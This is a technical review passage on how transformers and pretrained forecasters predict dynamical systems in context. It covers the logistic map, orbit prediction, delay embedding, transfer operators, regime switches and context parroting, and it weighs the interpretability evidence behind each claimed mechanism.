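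A failed search for P would be harder to interpret. A 32-layer network that filters 40 observations probably has to combine the updates in parallel, because it has fewer layers than observations. Its activations would then contain the coefficients of the combined updates, and the variance after each individual observation might never appear.

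## What does the network do when the system is nonlinear or chaotic?

Least squares, window regression and the Kalman filter all rely on matrices that act on every state in the same way. In a nonlinear system, no single matrix does this. The logistic map, a simple model of a population x with a limited food supply, shows why:

x(t+1) = r x(t) [1 − x(t)]

With r = 4, a population of 0.3 becomes 0.84 and then 0.5376. The first step multiplies the state by 2.8 and the second by 0.64, so no single multiplier fits both steps.

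At r = 4 the map is also chaotic, so tiny differences between states grow quickly. Starting from 0.301 instead of 0.3 changes the state eight steps later from 0.448 to 0.719. A network can still predict such a system a few steps ahead, but over longer periods it can at best predict how often the system visits each region.

A transformer could handle nonlinear systems in several ways. It could transform the state so that a linear fit works, or estimate the constants of an equation whose form it learned in training. It could compute forces and step forward, or fit the shape of the whole curve. It could also estimate how often each state follows another, without using an equation.

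### Features that make the fit linear

The logistic map is nonlinear in x, but the next state is a linear combination of x and x². If a and b are the unknown coefficients, the two transitions above give

0.3a + 0.09b = 0.84

0.84a + 0.7056b = 0.5376

The solution, a = 4 and b = −4, is the correct rule. Least squares therefore works once the network has computed x². Similarly, von Oswald and colleagues' networks computed a nonlinear function in their MLPs before fitting a matrix.

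Applying one matrix repeatedly is harder, because x² would also need a linear update rule. The square of the next state contains x³ and x⁴, whose next values contain still higher powers, so no finite list of powers is enough. Extended dynamic mode decomposition approximates the dynamics with a finite list of features, using least squares to fit one matrix that maps their values at each time step to their values at the next.

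In *Test-Time Forecasting*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) show that a single linear attention layer, applied repeatedly, performs gradient descent on this fit. They built a network that learns the features and then loops the layer, and tested it on a driven nonlinear spring, the Duffing oscillator, with a setting outside the training range. The forecasts stayed in one part of the chaotic attractor (the set of states to which the system keeps returning) after one loop, but covered the attractor after 32. Lai and colleagues designed the network around this algorithm, so the result shows that the method can work but not that ordinary transformers learn it.

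### Estimating the constants of a known equation

If every training system obeys the logistic map with a different r, one transition is enough to determine r. For example, if the state goes from 0.3 to 0.84, then r = 0.84/(0.3 × 0.7) = 4. Most equations require a search instead, and gradient descent can get stuck at a wrong value. Suppose a spring's position follows cos(2t) and the network's input covers times 0 to 10. Gradient descent with small steps that starts from a frequency of 2.9 stops near 2.76 instead of reaching 2, because every small change from 2.76 makes the fit worse, even though the mean squared error there is about 0.88.

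The construction by Ahmed and Yang avoids this by starting with a coarse search. The transformer compares the observations with the trajectories of many candidate parameter values, picks the best match, and improves it by gradient descent. It then feeds the result to a subnetwork that approximates the equation's solution. With enough layers and accurate subnetworks, the parameter error after n noisy observations is of order √(log n / n).

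The search needs few layers but a very wide network. The network's depth grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and its width grows in proportion to that number. Ten values for each of four parameters already give 10,000 candidates.

In this construction, the solution subnetwork can reach time t by taking K Euler steps of length t/K, in which case halving the error requires about twice as many layers. Ahmed and Yang also allow other approximations, so the theorem does not require a particular numerical method.

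The proof assumes that different parameters produce noticeably different trajectories. One of their test equations, a model of births and deaths, violates this assumption:

x′ = (b − d)x − cx²

A birth rate b of 1.2 and a death rate d of 0.2 give the same trajectory as b = 1.5 and d = 0.5. No method can recover b and d separately from such data, but a network can still predict the population from b − d and c.

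The construction shows that a transformer could approximate the maximum-likelihood estimate, which uses only the observations, but one experiment suggests that trained networks do something slightly different. Ahmed and Yang trained a network to estimate parameters from eight observations. With up to about 16 observations, its estimates closely matched the posterior mean, which is the average of the possible parameter values, weighted by how well they fit the observations and how common they were in training. The network was more accurate than maximum likelihood on these short contexts and less accurate on long ones. Training rewards the posterior mean, so the match does not show how the network computes it.

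*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) studies the second half of the task by giving the network the parameter r. A two-layer transformer with 8,304 weights was trained on the logistic map only for r between 2 and 3, where the population settles at a constant value. For larger r, the true map alternates between two values, then four, then eight, and eventually becomes chaotic. The network reproduced these doublings up to a cycle of 128 values. The intervals of r between doublings shrank by a factor of 4.6687, close to the theoretical limit of 4.6692.

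The network must have learned a rule that stays close to the logistic map, rx(1 − x), well outside its training range. To trace how r reaches the prediction, the study replaced an attention layer's output with the output from a run with a different r. The same intervention on a network that has to infer r from earlier states would test both how it infers r and how it uses r to predict the next state.

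A network trained to predict one step ahead may not need to identify the system's parameter. Duthé and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on fluid flowing past a cylinder, using the velocity at a single point. The flow depends on the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces, which they varied from 125 to 725 in training. The network's hidden states for different Reynolds numbers overlapped. The network still predicted well in the middle of the range, where flows with similar Reynolds numbers behave alike, but less well toward the ends. When they supplied the Reynolds number as an input, the hidden states separated, and reconstructing the whole flow from them became about 70 times more accurate.

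### Forces or ellipses

A planet's orbit can be described in two ways. Newton's law gives the force on the planet at each moment, from which one can calculate its next position. By Kepler's first law, the orbit is an ellipse with the sun at one focus, so one can fit the ellipse and continue along it.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, showed that a transformer could predict orbits accurately without having learned Newton's law of gravity. They trained it further to output forces, then used symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to compare its outputs with the true law.

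In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues trace part of the failure to the format of the input. The earlier network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own randomly initialized vector, so neighboring bins started with vectors no more alike than those of distant bins. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues used the raw coordinates instead and added noise to the training contexts. Without the noise, small errors built up in long forecasts until the planet fell into the sun or flew away.

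They then varied how many past positions the network could see. All orbits had the same sun, with eccentricities from 0 (a circle) to 0.8, and each consisted of 100 positions at intervals of 0.2. The best linear probes in any layer had these approximate R² values:

| Probed quantities | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the force and its two components | 0.999 | 0.9 |
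| Ellipse's semi-axes and Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector points from the sun to the closest point of the orbit, and its length depends on the eccentricity. As the context grew from 2 to 100, the force scores fell gradually and the ellipse scores rose. (The caption of one appendix figure gives the opposite direction, but the text and the main results agree on this one.)

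A context of two is enough for the force method because two positions also reveal the velocity. If r is the position and F the force per unit of mass, a simple finite-difference step is

r(t+1) = 2r(t) − r(t−1) + Δt² F(t), with F = −r/‖r‖³

The first two terms continue the last movement in a straight line, and the force term bends that path. Like an Euler step, this approximation works best over short intervals. For a circular orbit of radius 1 and Δt = 0.2, the step from (1, 0) leads to (0.9799, 0.1987), while the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

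The same finite-difference step fails on the tightest and most elongated orbits in the data. On these orbits the planet passes the sun at a distance of 0.1, and one interval later its true position is (−0.29, 0.29). The step puts it at (−3.51, 0.29), far outside the orbit. A network that predicts these close passes well must use a more accurate method, even if it encodes the force.

The probes also don't show whether the network uses the force. If a hidden state contains the predicted next position and the last two positions, a linear probe can compute r(t+1) − 2r(t) + r(t−1) and divide by Δt², which gives roughly the force however the network made the prediction. This could explain part of the long-context network's score of 0.9, but it is less likely to explain 0.999, because the approximation is worst where the force is largest. Liu and colleagues report no interventions, and Liao and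 Cao's pendulum experiments showed that a network can encode a physical quantity perfectly without using it.

Longer contexts also gave more accurate forecasts, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse method being less sensitive to noise. If each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the straight-line part of the finite-difference step has an error of about 0.22, which is more than the 0.2 that a planet on the circular orbit moves in one interval. Fitting a curve to many positions averages out much of this noise.

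Because the sun's mass is the same in every sequence, the network can store the law of gravity in its weights and needs the context only to locate the planet and its orbit. If the mass varied between sequences, two positions would no longer determine the next one. The short context that favors computing forces would then be too short for the network to infer their strength.

### Recovering unmeasured variables from past readings

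Often a network sees only one of a system's variables. Several past readings of that variable can then replace the unmeasured ones, as with the camera that recorded only a spring's position. This is called delay embedding.

By Takens' theorem (1981), if the system's states form a set of dimension d, then 2d + 1 readings of almost any one variable are enough in general to distinguish all of them. For example, a closed loop has dimension 1, so three readings are enough. Two readings would place the loop on a plane, where it may cross itself, and the crossing point would stand for two different states. In three dimensions, a slight shift removes the crossing.

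Duthé and colleagues tested whether attention can use past readings in this way. For the linear spring, two attention heads were enough. For nonlinear systems, an MLP has to follow the attention, because with fixed attention weights a head only averages its inputs. They used the Van der Pol oscillator with μ = 0.5:

q″ − μ(1 − q²)q′ + q = 0

The middle term feeds energy into the motion when q is between −1 and 1, and removes it otherwise. Small oscillations therefore grow, large ones shrink, and all of them approach the same repeating cycle. Since the states fill a plane, the theorem asks for five readings, and the transformers received five. The mean squared errors for the next step were:

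| Model | Position and velocity given | Only position given |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with the latest reading | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.025 |
| Polynomial in five readings | 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0022 |
| Transformer without order information | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0018 |
| Transformer with order information | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00002 |

Attention helps little when the model receives the full state, because the latest reading already determines the next. The transformers do far better than the MLP when given only the position, because the MLP cannot determine whether the mass is moving up or down.

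The transformer without order information gave nearly equal weight to all five readings. Averaging them still helps, because q is probably rising when the latest reading is above the recent average. With order information, the network could weight each reading separately. In networks whose hidden state was a single number, the same position led to two different attention outputs, depending on the phase of the cycle, which is direct evidence that attention supplied the missing information.

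Having enough readings does not guarantee a good reconstruction. In a model of a chemical reaction with diffusion, the states form a two-dimensional surface. Networks with two numbers in each hidden state squeezed this surface into a narrow curve, while networks with three represented it properly. Duthé and colleagues suggest that the network needs extra dimensions in its hidden state to unfold the surface before the MLP can use it.

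The oscillator network was trained on a single equation with a fixed μ, so it had no new rule to infer from the context. It used the context to reconstruct the state.

### Counting what follows what

The transfer operator maps the probability distribution over a system's states at one step to the distribution at the next, and it is linear no matter how nonlinear the system is. For example, an equal mixture of two distributions becomes an equal mixture of their successors one step later. A matrix can therefore approximate the operator.

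Ulam's method estimates this matrix by dividing the space of states into regions and counting the transitions between them. Take a system that moves between a left region L and a right region R, and suppose it produces this sequence:

L L L L R R R L L L L R R L L L

The 15 transitions give the following table:

| From | Count to L | Count to R | Probability of L | Probability of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
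| L | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| R | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The matrix of probabilities has eigenvalues 1 and 0.4. The eigenvalue 1 corresponds to the invariant distribution, two thirds L and one third R, which stays the same from step to step. The eigenvalue 0.4 determines how quickly the influence of the starting region fades. If the system starts in L, the probability of L falls from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.72, and its distance from two thirds shrinks to 40% of its previous value at each step. If the second eigenvalue were close to 1, the system would stay in one region for a long time before crossing to the other.

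If the network receives only one variable, it can count what follows each run of k readings. This method, k-gram counting, combines delay embedding with Ulam's method. In the camera's recordings, for example, the run 1, 0 is always followed by −1.

Two attention layers can implement the simplest version. The first copies the previous token into each position, as in token binding. The second attends equally to all positions whose previous token matches the current one, and averages the tokens there. In the example, the current token is the final L. Of the ten positions that follow an L, eight contain L and two contain R, so the average gives the correct probabilities of 0.8 for L and 0.2 for R. If only one position matches, the procedure reduces to copying the token at that position.

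### Forecasting a system after training on another

*Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, by Bao, Lai and Gilpin, argues that trained networks use delay embedding and then estimate the transfer operator. The researchers used transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. They trained each network on one variable of one system, dividing the variable's values into 100 bins that served as tokens. The network's context held the last 512 tokens. When they tested the network on a different system, its forecasts beat simple baselines such as predicting the average.

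They tracked the errors of 100 networks during training. Each network was trained on one system and tested on both that system and another. On new trajectories from the training system, the error fell, rose as the network overfitted, and later fell again. On the other system, the error followed a similar pattern, but earlier in training. They conclude that the network picks up knowledge that transfers to other systems early on, and that specializing in the training system then limits this transfer.

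Across 500 pairs, the loss on the new system increased with its difference from the training system, with a rank correlation of 0.72. To explain this, Bao and colleagues write the loss as

loss ≈ unpredictability of the new system + divergence between the two systems' transition probabilities

This is also the loss of a network that ignores the context and applies the transition probabilities of its training system. If a network estimated the new system's probabilities perfectly, its loss would be the first term alone. The correlation therefore suggests that the networks carried over some of what they had learned about the training system, so their procedure was not fully general.

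The evidence for delay embedding comes from the Lorenz-96 system, a ring of interacting variables that can be set to any size. Bao and colleagues used up to 25 variables but gave the network only one. They compared its predictions with those of Markov chains that predict from the last k tokens. The best-matching k grew in proportion to the attractor's dimension, as Takens' theorem suggests. All the networks had been trained on three-variable systems, so they must have adjusted to the new data.

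They added the identity matrix to each of the two layers' attention matrices, to represent the direct path around attention, and then multiplied the two results. The product estimates how strongly each position can influence every other. Its stable rank, a measure of how many independent patterns a matrix contains, also grew with the attractor's dimension.

This is the study's main internal evidence, and it is indirect. The calculation leaves out the values that attention carries and everything the MLPs do. A higher rank shows that the network attends in more varied ways to more complex data, but other forecasting methods might also require that variety.

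Bao and colleagues estimated the transfer operator from the network's outputs. They grouped contexts by their last k tokens, recorded what the network predicted next, and built a transition table. They compared it with a table for the true system, which they built from all the variables using Ulam's method. The two tables describe the states in different coordinates, so their entries do not correspond, but their eigenvalues can still agree because they measure time scales. The leading eigenvalues matched closely, and the regions where the system lingers were also similar.

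Any sufficiently accurate forecaster would pass this test. If a network estimated rates of change and took numerical steps, tabulating its predictions in the same way would give nearly the same eigenvalues. Bao and colleagues consider this alternative but prefer the transfer operator as the explanation because the network's outputs resemble a Markov chain. Accurate numerical steps would produce that resemblance too.

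They also found that the error in the network's invariant distribution fell roughly as one over the context length. Counting predicts this. If a state has M possible successors and has occurred N times, the expected divergence between the estimated and true probabilities is about

(M − 1)/(2N)

With two possible successors, the error is 0.05 after 10 occurrences of a state and 0.005 after 100. The number of occurrences, N, grows in proportion to the context length, so the error falls in inverse proportion to it. Many other estimators improve at this rate, including one that counts how often each state occurs and ignores the transitions, so the scaling is consistent with a transition table but doesn't show that the network uses one.

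Exact counting would also need more data than the context provides. A vocabulary of 100 tokens allows a million possible runs of three, and the context holds only 512 tokens. Smooth trajectories visit a small share of these runs, but for high-dimensional systems most long runs would still occur once or never. A network that uses many past tokens probably has to pool similar histories, which would make its method closer to a weighted average over neighbors than to a table of counts.

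Shuffling the labels of the 100 bins in a test sequence would help separate these possibilities. Shuffling would rename the bins but keep the transition counts, so a network that counts exact matches should predict equally well. One that relies on neighboring bins having similar values, or that estimates rates of change, should do much worse. An intervention could then test the counting circuit directly. In the sequence of L and R, changing the value that attention reads at one of the ten matching positions from L to R should lower the predicted probability of L from 0.8 to 0.7.

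## What happens when the context holds several systems or a changing one?

Fitting a matrix and counting transitions both assume that a single rule produced the whole context. If the rule changes partway through, the fit mixes the old rule with the new one. Take the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.25, in which each entry is half the one before. Suppose the system then switches to doubling, so that the sequence continues 0.5, 1. Least squares over all four transitions gives

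(0.5 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.25) = 1.25/1.5625 = 0.8

The prediction for the next entry is then 0.8 instead of 2, although no part of the sequence follows a rule of multiplying by 0.8.

Networks trained on contexts with a single system adapt slowly to such a switch. When Balim and colleagues replaced the system with a new random one at step 50, their transformer's error jumped and took about 50 steps to return to its earlier level, compared with about 20 steps to reach that level at the start of a trajectory. They attribute the delay to observations from the old system that remain in the context.

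*On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (Tang, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) compared a two-layer transformer with a selective state-space model, a recurrent network that controls how much of each input enters its running summary. Both were trained on 50-step trajectories without switches and tested on trajectories with a switch halfway. Both adapted, but the state-space model recovered faster and reached a lower error. In another test, a transformer trained on 30 steps predicted worse beyond step 30. If the networks in the earlier study were trained only on 50-step trajectories, some of their slow recovery could come simply from being tested beyond that length.

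A simple remedy is to give old data less weight. If each transition in the example counts half as much as the one after it, the estimate rises from 0.8 to 1.4. In *Learning to Adapt*, Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026) studied a form of linear attention that does this by multiplying its accumulated sum by a factor λ at every step, so that λ = 1 gives ordinary linear attention. Their task was regression on independent inputs, with true coefficients that drift at random. A λ below 1 worked better in both their approximate analysis and their experiments. Reducing the weight of old data suits gradual drift, but after an abrupt switch the estimate still mixes the two rules for a while, and when nothing has changed, useful data counts for too little.

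### What an ideal predictor would do

If labels show which system produced each part of the context, the ideal predictor fits each system separately. When a system returns, the predictor retrieves that system's fit and applies it to the system's last state.

Without labels, the predictor has to consider every time k at which the rule might have changed:

prediction = Σₖ (probability of a switch after transition k) × (prediction from the transitions after k)

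This is Bayesian model averaging. The probabilities depend on how well two separate rules, one on each side of k, fit the data. In the example, only a switch after the second transition fits all four transitions exactly. With little noise, that possibility gets nearly all the weight, so the prediction is close to 2.

### Several labeled systems in one context

Daniels and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 2.42 million parameters on sequences of 251 entries. Each sequence jumps between noiseless systems with random orthogonal 5 × 5 matrices. An opening and a closing label mark each segment. When a system returns, it has the same labels as before and continues from where it stopped. The labels are reassigned for every sequence, so the network has to learn from the context which label goes with which system.

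They first tested it on single, uninterrupted systems and compared it with their reference method, the pseudoinverse predictor. This method solves for W from the transitions seen so far, using the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary matrix inverse when one exists. With fewer than five transitions, many matrices fit the data, and the pseudoinverse gives the smallest, which sends every direction not yet seen to zero.

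After 62.5 million training examples, the network's errors on the early entries closely matched those of the pseudoinverse predictor. A random orthogonal matrix is equally likely to send an unseen direction one way or the opposite way, so zero is the best guess. Any well-trained network should therefore make similar predictions, whether or not it computes a pseudoinverse. Later in the sequence, the pseudoinverse predictor makes no errors, while the network's median squared error never fell below about 0.0002. (Always predicting zero would give an average squared error of 1, the average squared length of the states.) Daniels and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the limited precision of transformers, although transformers have reached errors of about 10⁻⁸ on regression problems.

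To test recall, they showed the network ten states from each of several systems, then the label of the first system and its next ten states. The necessary abilities appeared at different times in training:

- Early on, data from previous segments interfered with predictions for a new system, as one would expect from a single fit. The network learned to start afresh after about 2 million examples.
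- It then became better at continuing a system that had returned, once it had seen one state of the new segment.
- Predicting that first state from the label alone came much later and abruptly, after about 15 million examples with one earlier system and 25 million with five.

This order is surprising because the label contains all the information needed for both kinds of prediction. But only one entry in each segment depends entirely on the label, and Daniels and colleagues suggest that an approximate method that works for most entries reduces the pressure to learn a better one.

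### Labels for the first prediction, observations for the rest

The order suggests two methods. In label-based recall, the network uses the label to find the right system. In observation-based recall, it works out which earlier system could have produced the latest state. Suppose an earlier system with matrix W stopped at state a. If the first state of the new segment equals Wa, that system has returned, regardless of the label.

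Daniels and colleagues distinguished the methods by replacing the final label with that of another system in the context. The error of the first prediction rose sharply at the stage of training when it normally falls, so the network was using the false label. The later predictions hardly changed. With two systems and 20 million training examples, the median squared error of the second prediction was about 0.02 with either the correct or the false label.

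In another experiment, they chose the trajectories so that all the systems reached the same next state. The first state after the label therefore no longer showed which system had returned, though the label still did. The network predicted this shared state correctly but failed on the one after it. With two systems, the error on the second prediction was near 1, compared with about 0.01 in the ordinary test. The network therefore did not use the label effectively for its second prediction, even though it had used it for the first.

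The network also fell short of ideal observation-based recall. A predictor that ignored the label could average the next states of the two systems, for an average error of 0.5. After one more state, it could identify which system had returned and make no further errors, but the network's third prediction was still much worse than usual. Such coincidences practically never occur in training, so learning to handle them would barely have reduced the training error. However, the network's later predictions also got worse in ordinary tests as the number of systems grew, while the error of its first prediction stayed near 0.015. Label-based recall would have kept the later errors steady too.

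The methods are not fully separate. When an old system returned under a new label, the network at first ignored the label and continued the system correctly. After about 30 million training examples, it began to treat the segment at least partly as a new system, so the label had started to affect later predictions. When a new system appeared under an old label, the network did as well from the second prediction on as it did with a correct label.

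### Separate circuits for the two predictions

Daniels and colleagues also looked for the connections behind each prediction with edge pruning. This method learns which connections between attention heads and MLPs to keep, balancing a small number of connections against a low prediction error. They pruned the network once for the first prediction after the label and once for the second:

| Network | Connections | Error of first prediction | Error of second prediction |
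|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Pruned for the first | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Pruned for the second | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Each pruned network did fairly well on its own task and badly on the other, and the two shared no connections. Daniels and colleagues conclude that the original network mostly uses different mechanisms for consecutive entries.

The lack of overlap is weak evidence for two methods. Two random sets of 200 and 40 connections would share about 0.24 connections on average, and a network may contain several subnetworks that do the same job. The pruning also used a single arrangement of five systems and varied only the starting states, so the returning system always had the same matrix. The surviving connections might suit that matrix without being able to infer others. The pruned network also came from an earlier training run, with matrices drawn from a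 different distribution. The experiments with altered labels and states are better evidence for two methods, because they change the information available and show which predictions depend on it.

### When labels are easier to use

Label-based recall does not always come last. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences of whole numbers from 0 to 126. Each sequence follows a rule that takes a fixed combination of the previous two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 127. A two-layer network learned ten such rules when a label before each number named the rule. When it had to infer the rule from the sequence, the same network learned only two, or five if the rules were introduced one at a time.

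The tags probably helped so much because each one meant the same thing in every sequence, so the network could store its meaning in its weights. The labels that Daniels and colleagues used were given new meanings in each sequence.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the networks without tags depended on the whole context. They gave networks trained on two rules a random opening followed by a short stretch that obeyed one of the rules. The networks continued that rule with at least 98% accuracy, so they were not fitting one rule to the whole context. However, the task only required selecting between two rules learned in training, which is easier than estimating a new matrix from a few transitions.

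### A switch without a label

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, study switches to a rule that the network has not seen. They prove that a four-layer transformer can approximate Bayesian averaging over switch times in linear regression. The first layer computes running sums of the products that least squares needs. The second layer retrieves the sums at each possible switch time and subtracts them from the latest ones.

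In the halving and doubling example, the two sums are 0.625 and 1.25 after the second transition, and 1.25 and 1.5625 after the fourth. Subtracting the earlier sums from the later ones leaves 0.625 and 0.3125, and their ratio is 2, the multiplier in the new rule. The remaining layers calculate a prediction and a probability for each possible switch time. The construction needs roughly one attention head for each of these times, or a single head if the network knows when the switch happens. The proof allows the MLPs to be as wide as necessary, so it does not show that a network of practical size could do this accurately.

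They then trained transformers on 40-step trajectories of fully observed linear systems with one switch, which came at a random step between 15 and 25 in training and always at step 17 in the tests. Some networks received no position information, while others received position signals that revealed the time of the switch, either from the start or only once it had happened.

The errors of the network without position information closely followed those of Bayesian averaging. The network given the switch time from the start matched regularized least squares (ridge regression) on the correct segment. The network given the switch time afterward made one large error at the switch and then matched the network that had it from the start.

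An ideal predictor that is not given the switch time should allow for a switch before it happens. If no switch has happened at steps 15 or 16, the chance that it comes at step 17 is 1/9. The new matrix is equally likely to push the state in either direction, so the best prediction is 8/9 of the old rule's prediction. Dudley and colleagues saw signs of this in a similar regression experiment, where the networks that were not given the switch time predicted less accurately before the switch than the network that was.

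In another regression test, the new coefficients were nearly the negative of the old ones. The informed network matched a method that uses the old data to predict the new rule. So it had learned to do more than discard the data from before the switch, which is all the construction does when the switch time is known.

The only evidence here is that error curves match, which reveals little about the internal computation when the reference method is the best possible one. Dudley and colleagues point out that their construction does not show what a network learns in training. The construction also uses position information to turn averages into sums and to retrieve them, but the network that tracked Bayesian averaging was given no position information. That network could have inferred positions from the causal mask, which blocks attention to later tokens, but it cannot have used this exact construction.

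A simpler method might produce much the same curve: the network could give little weight to everything before an unusually large prediction error. When the two systems are very different, Bayesian averaging also soon puts most of its weight on one switch time, so the two methods would be hard to tell apart. Switches between similar systems would distinguish them better, because averaging should then give weight to several possible switch times, while a network that relies on a large error might miss the change.

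## Do large pretrained models use the same procedures?

Nearly all the networks described so far were trained on dynamical systems or regression problems, so their training directly rewarded learning a fitting procedure. Language models train mostly on text, and general-purpose time-series forecasters train on large collections of real and simulated measurements. Both can continue a trajectory from a system they have not seen. Researchers have studied how they do this mainly by examining their outputs, and mostly on random or chaotic systems rather than linear ones, where least squares is the obvious candidate. So far, the results look more like finding similar moments earlier in the context than fitting a matrix.

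### Reading transition probabilities from digits

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, gave trajectories to LLaMA-2 (2023), mainly the version with 13 billion parameters. The prompts contained about 1,000 states, rescaled to lie between 1.50 and 8.50, usually written with three digits, and separated by commas. The prompts included no instructions or description of the system.

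A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, which here is a digit. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to 5 as the first digit and, after a 5, a probability of 0.5 to 3 as the second. The probability that the next state begins with 5.3 is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Liu and colleagues worked through the possible digits in this way to recover the model's whole distribution for the next state, then compared it with the true one.

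The experiments covered Markov chains, the logistic map with and without noise, one variable of the chaotic Lorenz system (a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere), and two kinds of random walk. For all of these except the random walks, the error fell roughly as a power of the context length, so each doubling of the context reduced the error by about the same factor.

On the noisy logistic map, LLaMA-2 also had to predict how uncertain the next state was. With r = 3.9 and small disturbances, the spread of the next state is proportional to 3.9|1 − 2x|, which is four times as large at x = 0.1 as at x = 0.4. LLaMA-2's predictions followed this pattern, but they matched it best when Liu and colleagues lowered the temperature from the usual 1 to 0.7. Temperature controls how spread out the output probabilities are, so the predictions were probably too spread out at 1.

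Despite the paper's title, these results show that LLaMA-2 can estimate transition probabilities, but not that it finds the equation behind them. On four-state Markov chains, its error curve resembled that of a bigram model, which counts transitions between states. On the noisy logistic map, its curve resembled that of a small neural network trained from scratch on the same data, though LLaMA-2 did better than the network with long contexts.

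Exact counting can't be the whole explanation. When a chain had nine or more states, the error hardly fell as the context grew, even in the version with 70 billion parameters. Counting would have kept reducing the error. After 1,000 transitions among nine states, each state has occurred about 111 times, and the expected divergence of the counted estimates from the true probabilities is about 8/(2 × 111), or 0.036. The much smaller networks that Gibson and colleagues trained on Markov chains learned to estimate probabilities for ten states, so a large general model may lack a procedure that training produces in a small specialized one.

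On the random walks, the error stopped falling after about 100 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may ignore older data because the walk drifts away from its earlier values. But every step in an ordinary random walk has the same distribution, so a model that pooled the differences between successive states could have learned from every step. The plateau suggests that LLaMA-2 relied more on earlier states with values close to the current one, which become scarce when the walk reaches new values.

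### Smoothing around earlier values

In *Density estimation with LLMs*, the same group (Liu, Boullé and colleagues, 2024) studied how language models turn past values into probabilities when the data have no dynamics. They prompted LLaMA-2, Gemma (2024) and Mistral-7B-v0.3 (2024) with up to 200 independent two-digit numbers and recorded the distribution each model predicted for the next number. Learning a transition rule involves estimating such a distribution for every possible current state.

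They compared the predictions with kernel density estimation, a standard method that places a small bump of probability, the kernel, on every observed value and averages the bumps:

p(x) = (1/nh) Σᵢ K((x − Xᵢ)/h)

Here X₁ to Xₙ are the observations, K is the shape of the bump and h is its width. Suppose the observations are 40, 44 and 60, and K is a bell curve. Two choices of width give these approximate probabilities for the next number:

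| Next number | h = 4 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 0% |
| 60 | 3.3% | 13.3% |

The number 42 gets a substantial probability, even though it has not occurred, because the observed values 40 and 44 are close to it. A wider kernel spreads probability farther from the observed values, so a sensible approach is to start with a wide kernel and narrow it as data accumulate. The textbook rule makes the kernel width h proportional to n^(−1/5), where n is the number of observations, which reduces the width to about 35% of its starting value after 200 observations.

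Liu and colleagues searched for the kernel width and shape that best reproduced each model's predictions. In LLaMA-2, the fitted width shrank much faster than under the textbook rule. Their kernel K(u) is proportional to exp(−|bu|ˢ), where b keeps the variance at one and s sets the shape (s = 2 gives a bell curve). For LLaMA-2 on a narrow bell-shaped distribution, s began near 0.1, which gives a tall spike with very long tails, and rose to about 1. The initial kernel therefore gives extra weight to exact repeats but still leaves some probability for distant numbers.

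Smoothing could also explain why LLaMA-2's predictions for the logistic map were too spread out, because a kernel adds its variance to that of the data. If the standard deviation is 3 for the data and 4 for the kernel, it is 5 for the estimate.

The fit was close but not exact for all the models. As a control, Liu and colleagues tried to imitate a histogram method with the adjustable kernel. The histogram method counts each number separately, starting every count at one. The kernel could not reproduce it well, so it can't imitate every method. But the kernel is more flexible than its two parameters suggest, because Liu and colleagues refitted both at every context length. A stricter test would use the widths and shapes fitted on one distribution, unchanged, to predict the model's outputs on another.

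### Copying the closest precedent

Kernels can also produce forecasts, as in Goel and Bartlett's construction. The kernel compares the last D values with every earlier stretch of D values, and the forecast is an average of what followed each stretch, weighted by similarity. A very wide kernel weights all stretches equally, so the forecast is the average of the context, while a very narrow one puts all the weight on the closest match. If only exact matches count, the method becomes k-gram counting, which *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* proposes that small trained networks use.

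Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, studied the version that uses only the closest match. Suppose the context is 2.0, 5.1, 8.9, 4.0, 2.1, 5.0 and D is 2. The last two values are closest to 2.0, 5.1, so the method copies the values that followed that pair: 8.9, 4.0, 2.1, 5.0. When it reaches the end of the context, it repeats those four values for as long as necessary.

They compared this method with six pretrained forecasters on 135 chaotic systems, giving each method 512 past values of one variable. Parroting had the lowest average error. The next table shows how long some of the forecasts stayed accurate, in Lyapunov times (the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7):

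| Method | Noise of 0.1% | Noise of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Context parroting | 2.17 | 1.04 |
| Chronos (2024) | 1.68 | 0.89 |
| TimesFM-2.0 (2024) | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| Time-MoE (2025) | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Chronos-Bolt (2024) | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The other two forecasters were Moirai-2.0 (2025) and DynaMix (2025), a recurrent network trained on chaotic systems. Moirai-2.0 had a slightly lower average error than parroting on a turbulent flow, and Chronos did better than parroting when the context was short.

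These comparisons show that the forecasters make poor use of a long context, but losing to parroting doesn't show that a model parrots. The evidence that Chronos parrots is that its forecasts often follow what came after an earlier, similar stretch. Forecasts from TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt tended instead to flatten toward the mean. Zhang and Gilpin point out that TimesFM and Time-MoE were trained on squared error, which rewards predicting the mean once the future becomes unpredictable. Chronos was trained to assign probabilities to binned values. Zhang and Gilpin's general claim that pretrained forecasters often parrot is therefore well supported only for Chronos. Its success on short contexts shows that it has other methods too, and they suggest that it may continue local trends.

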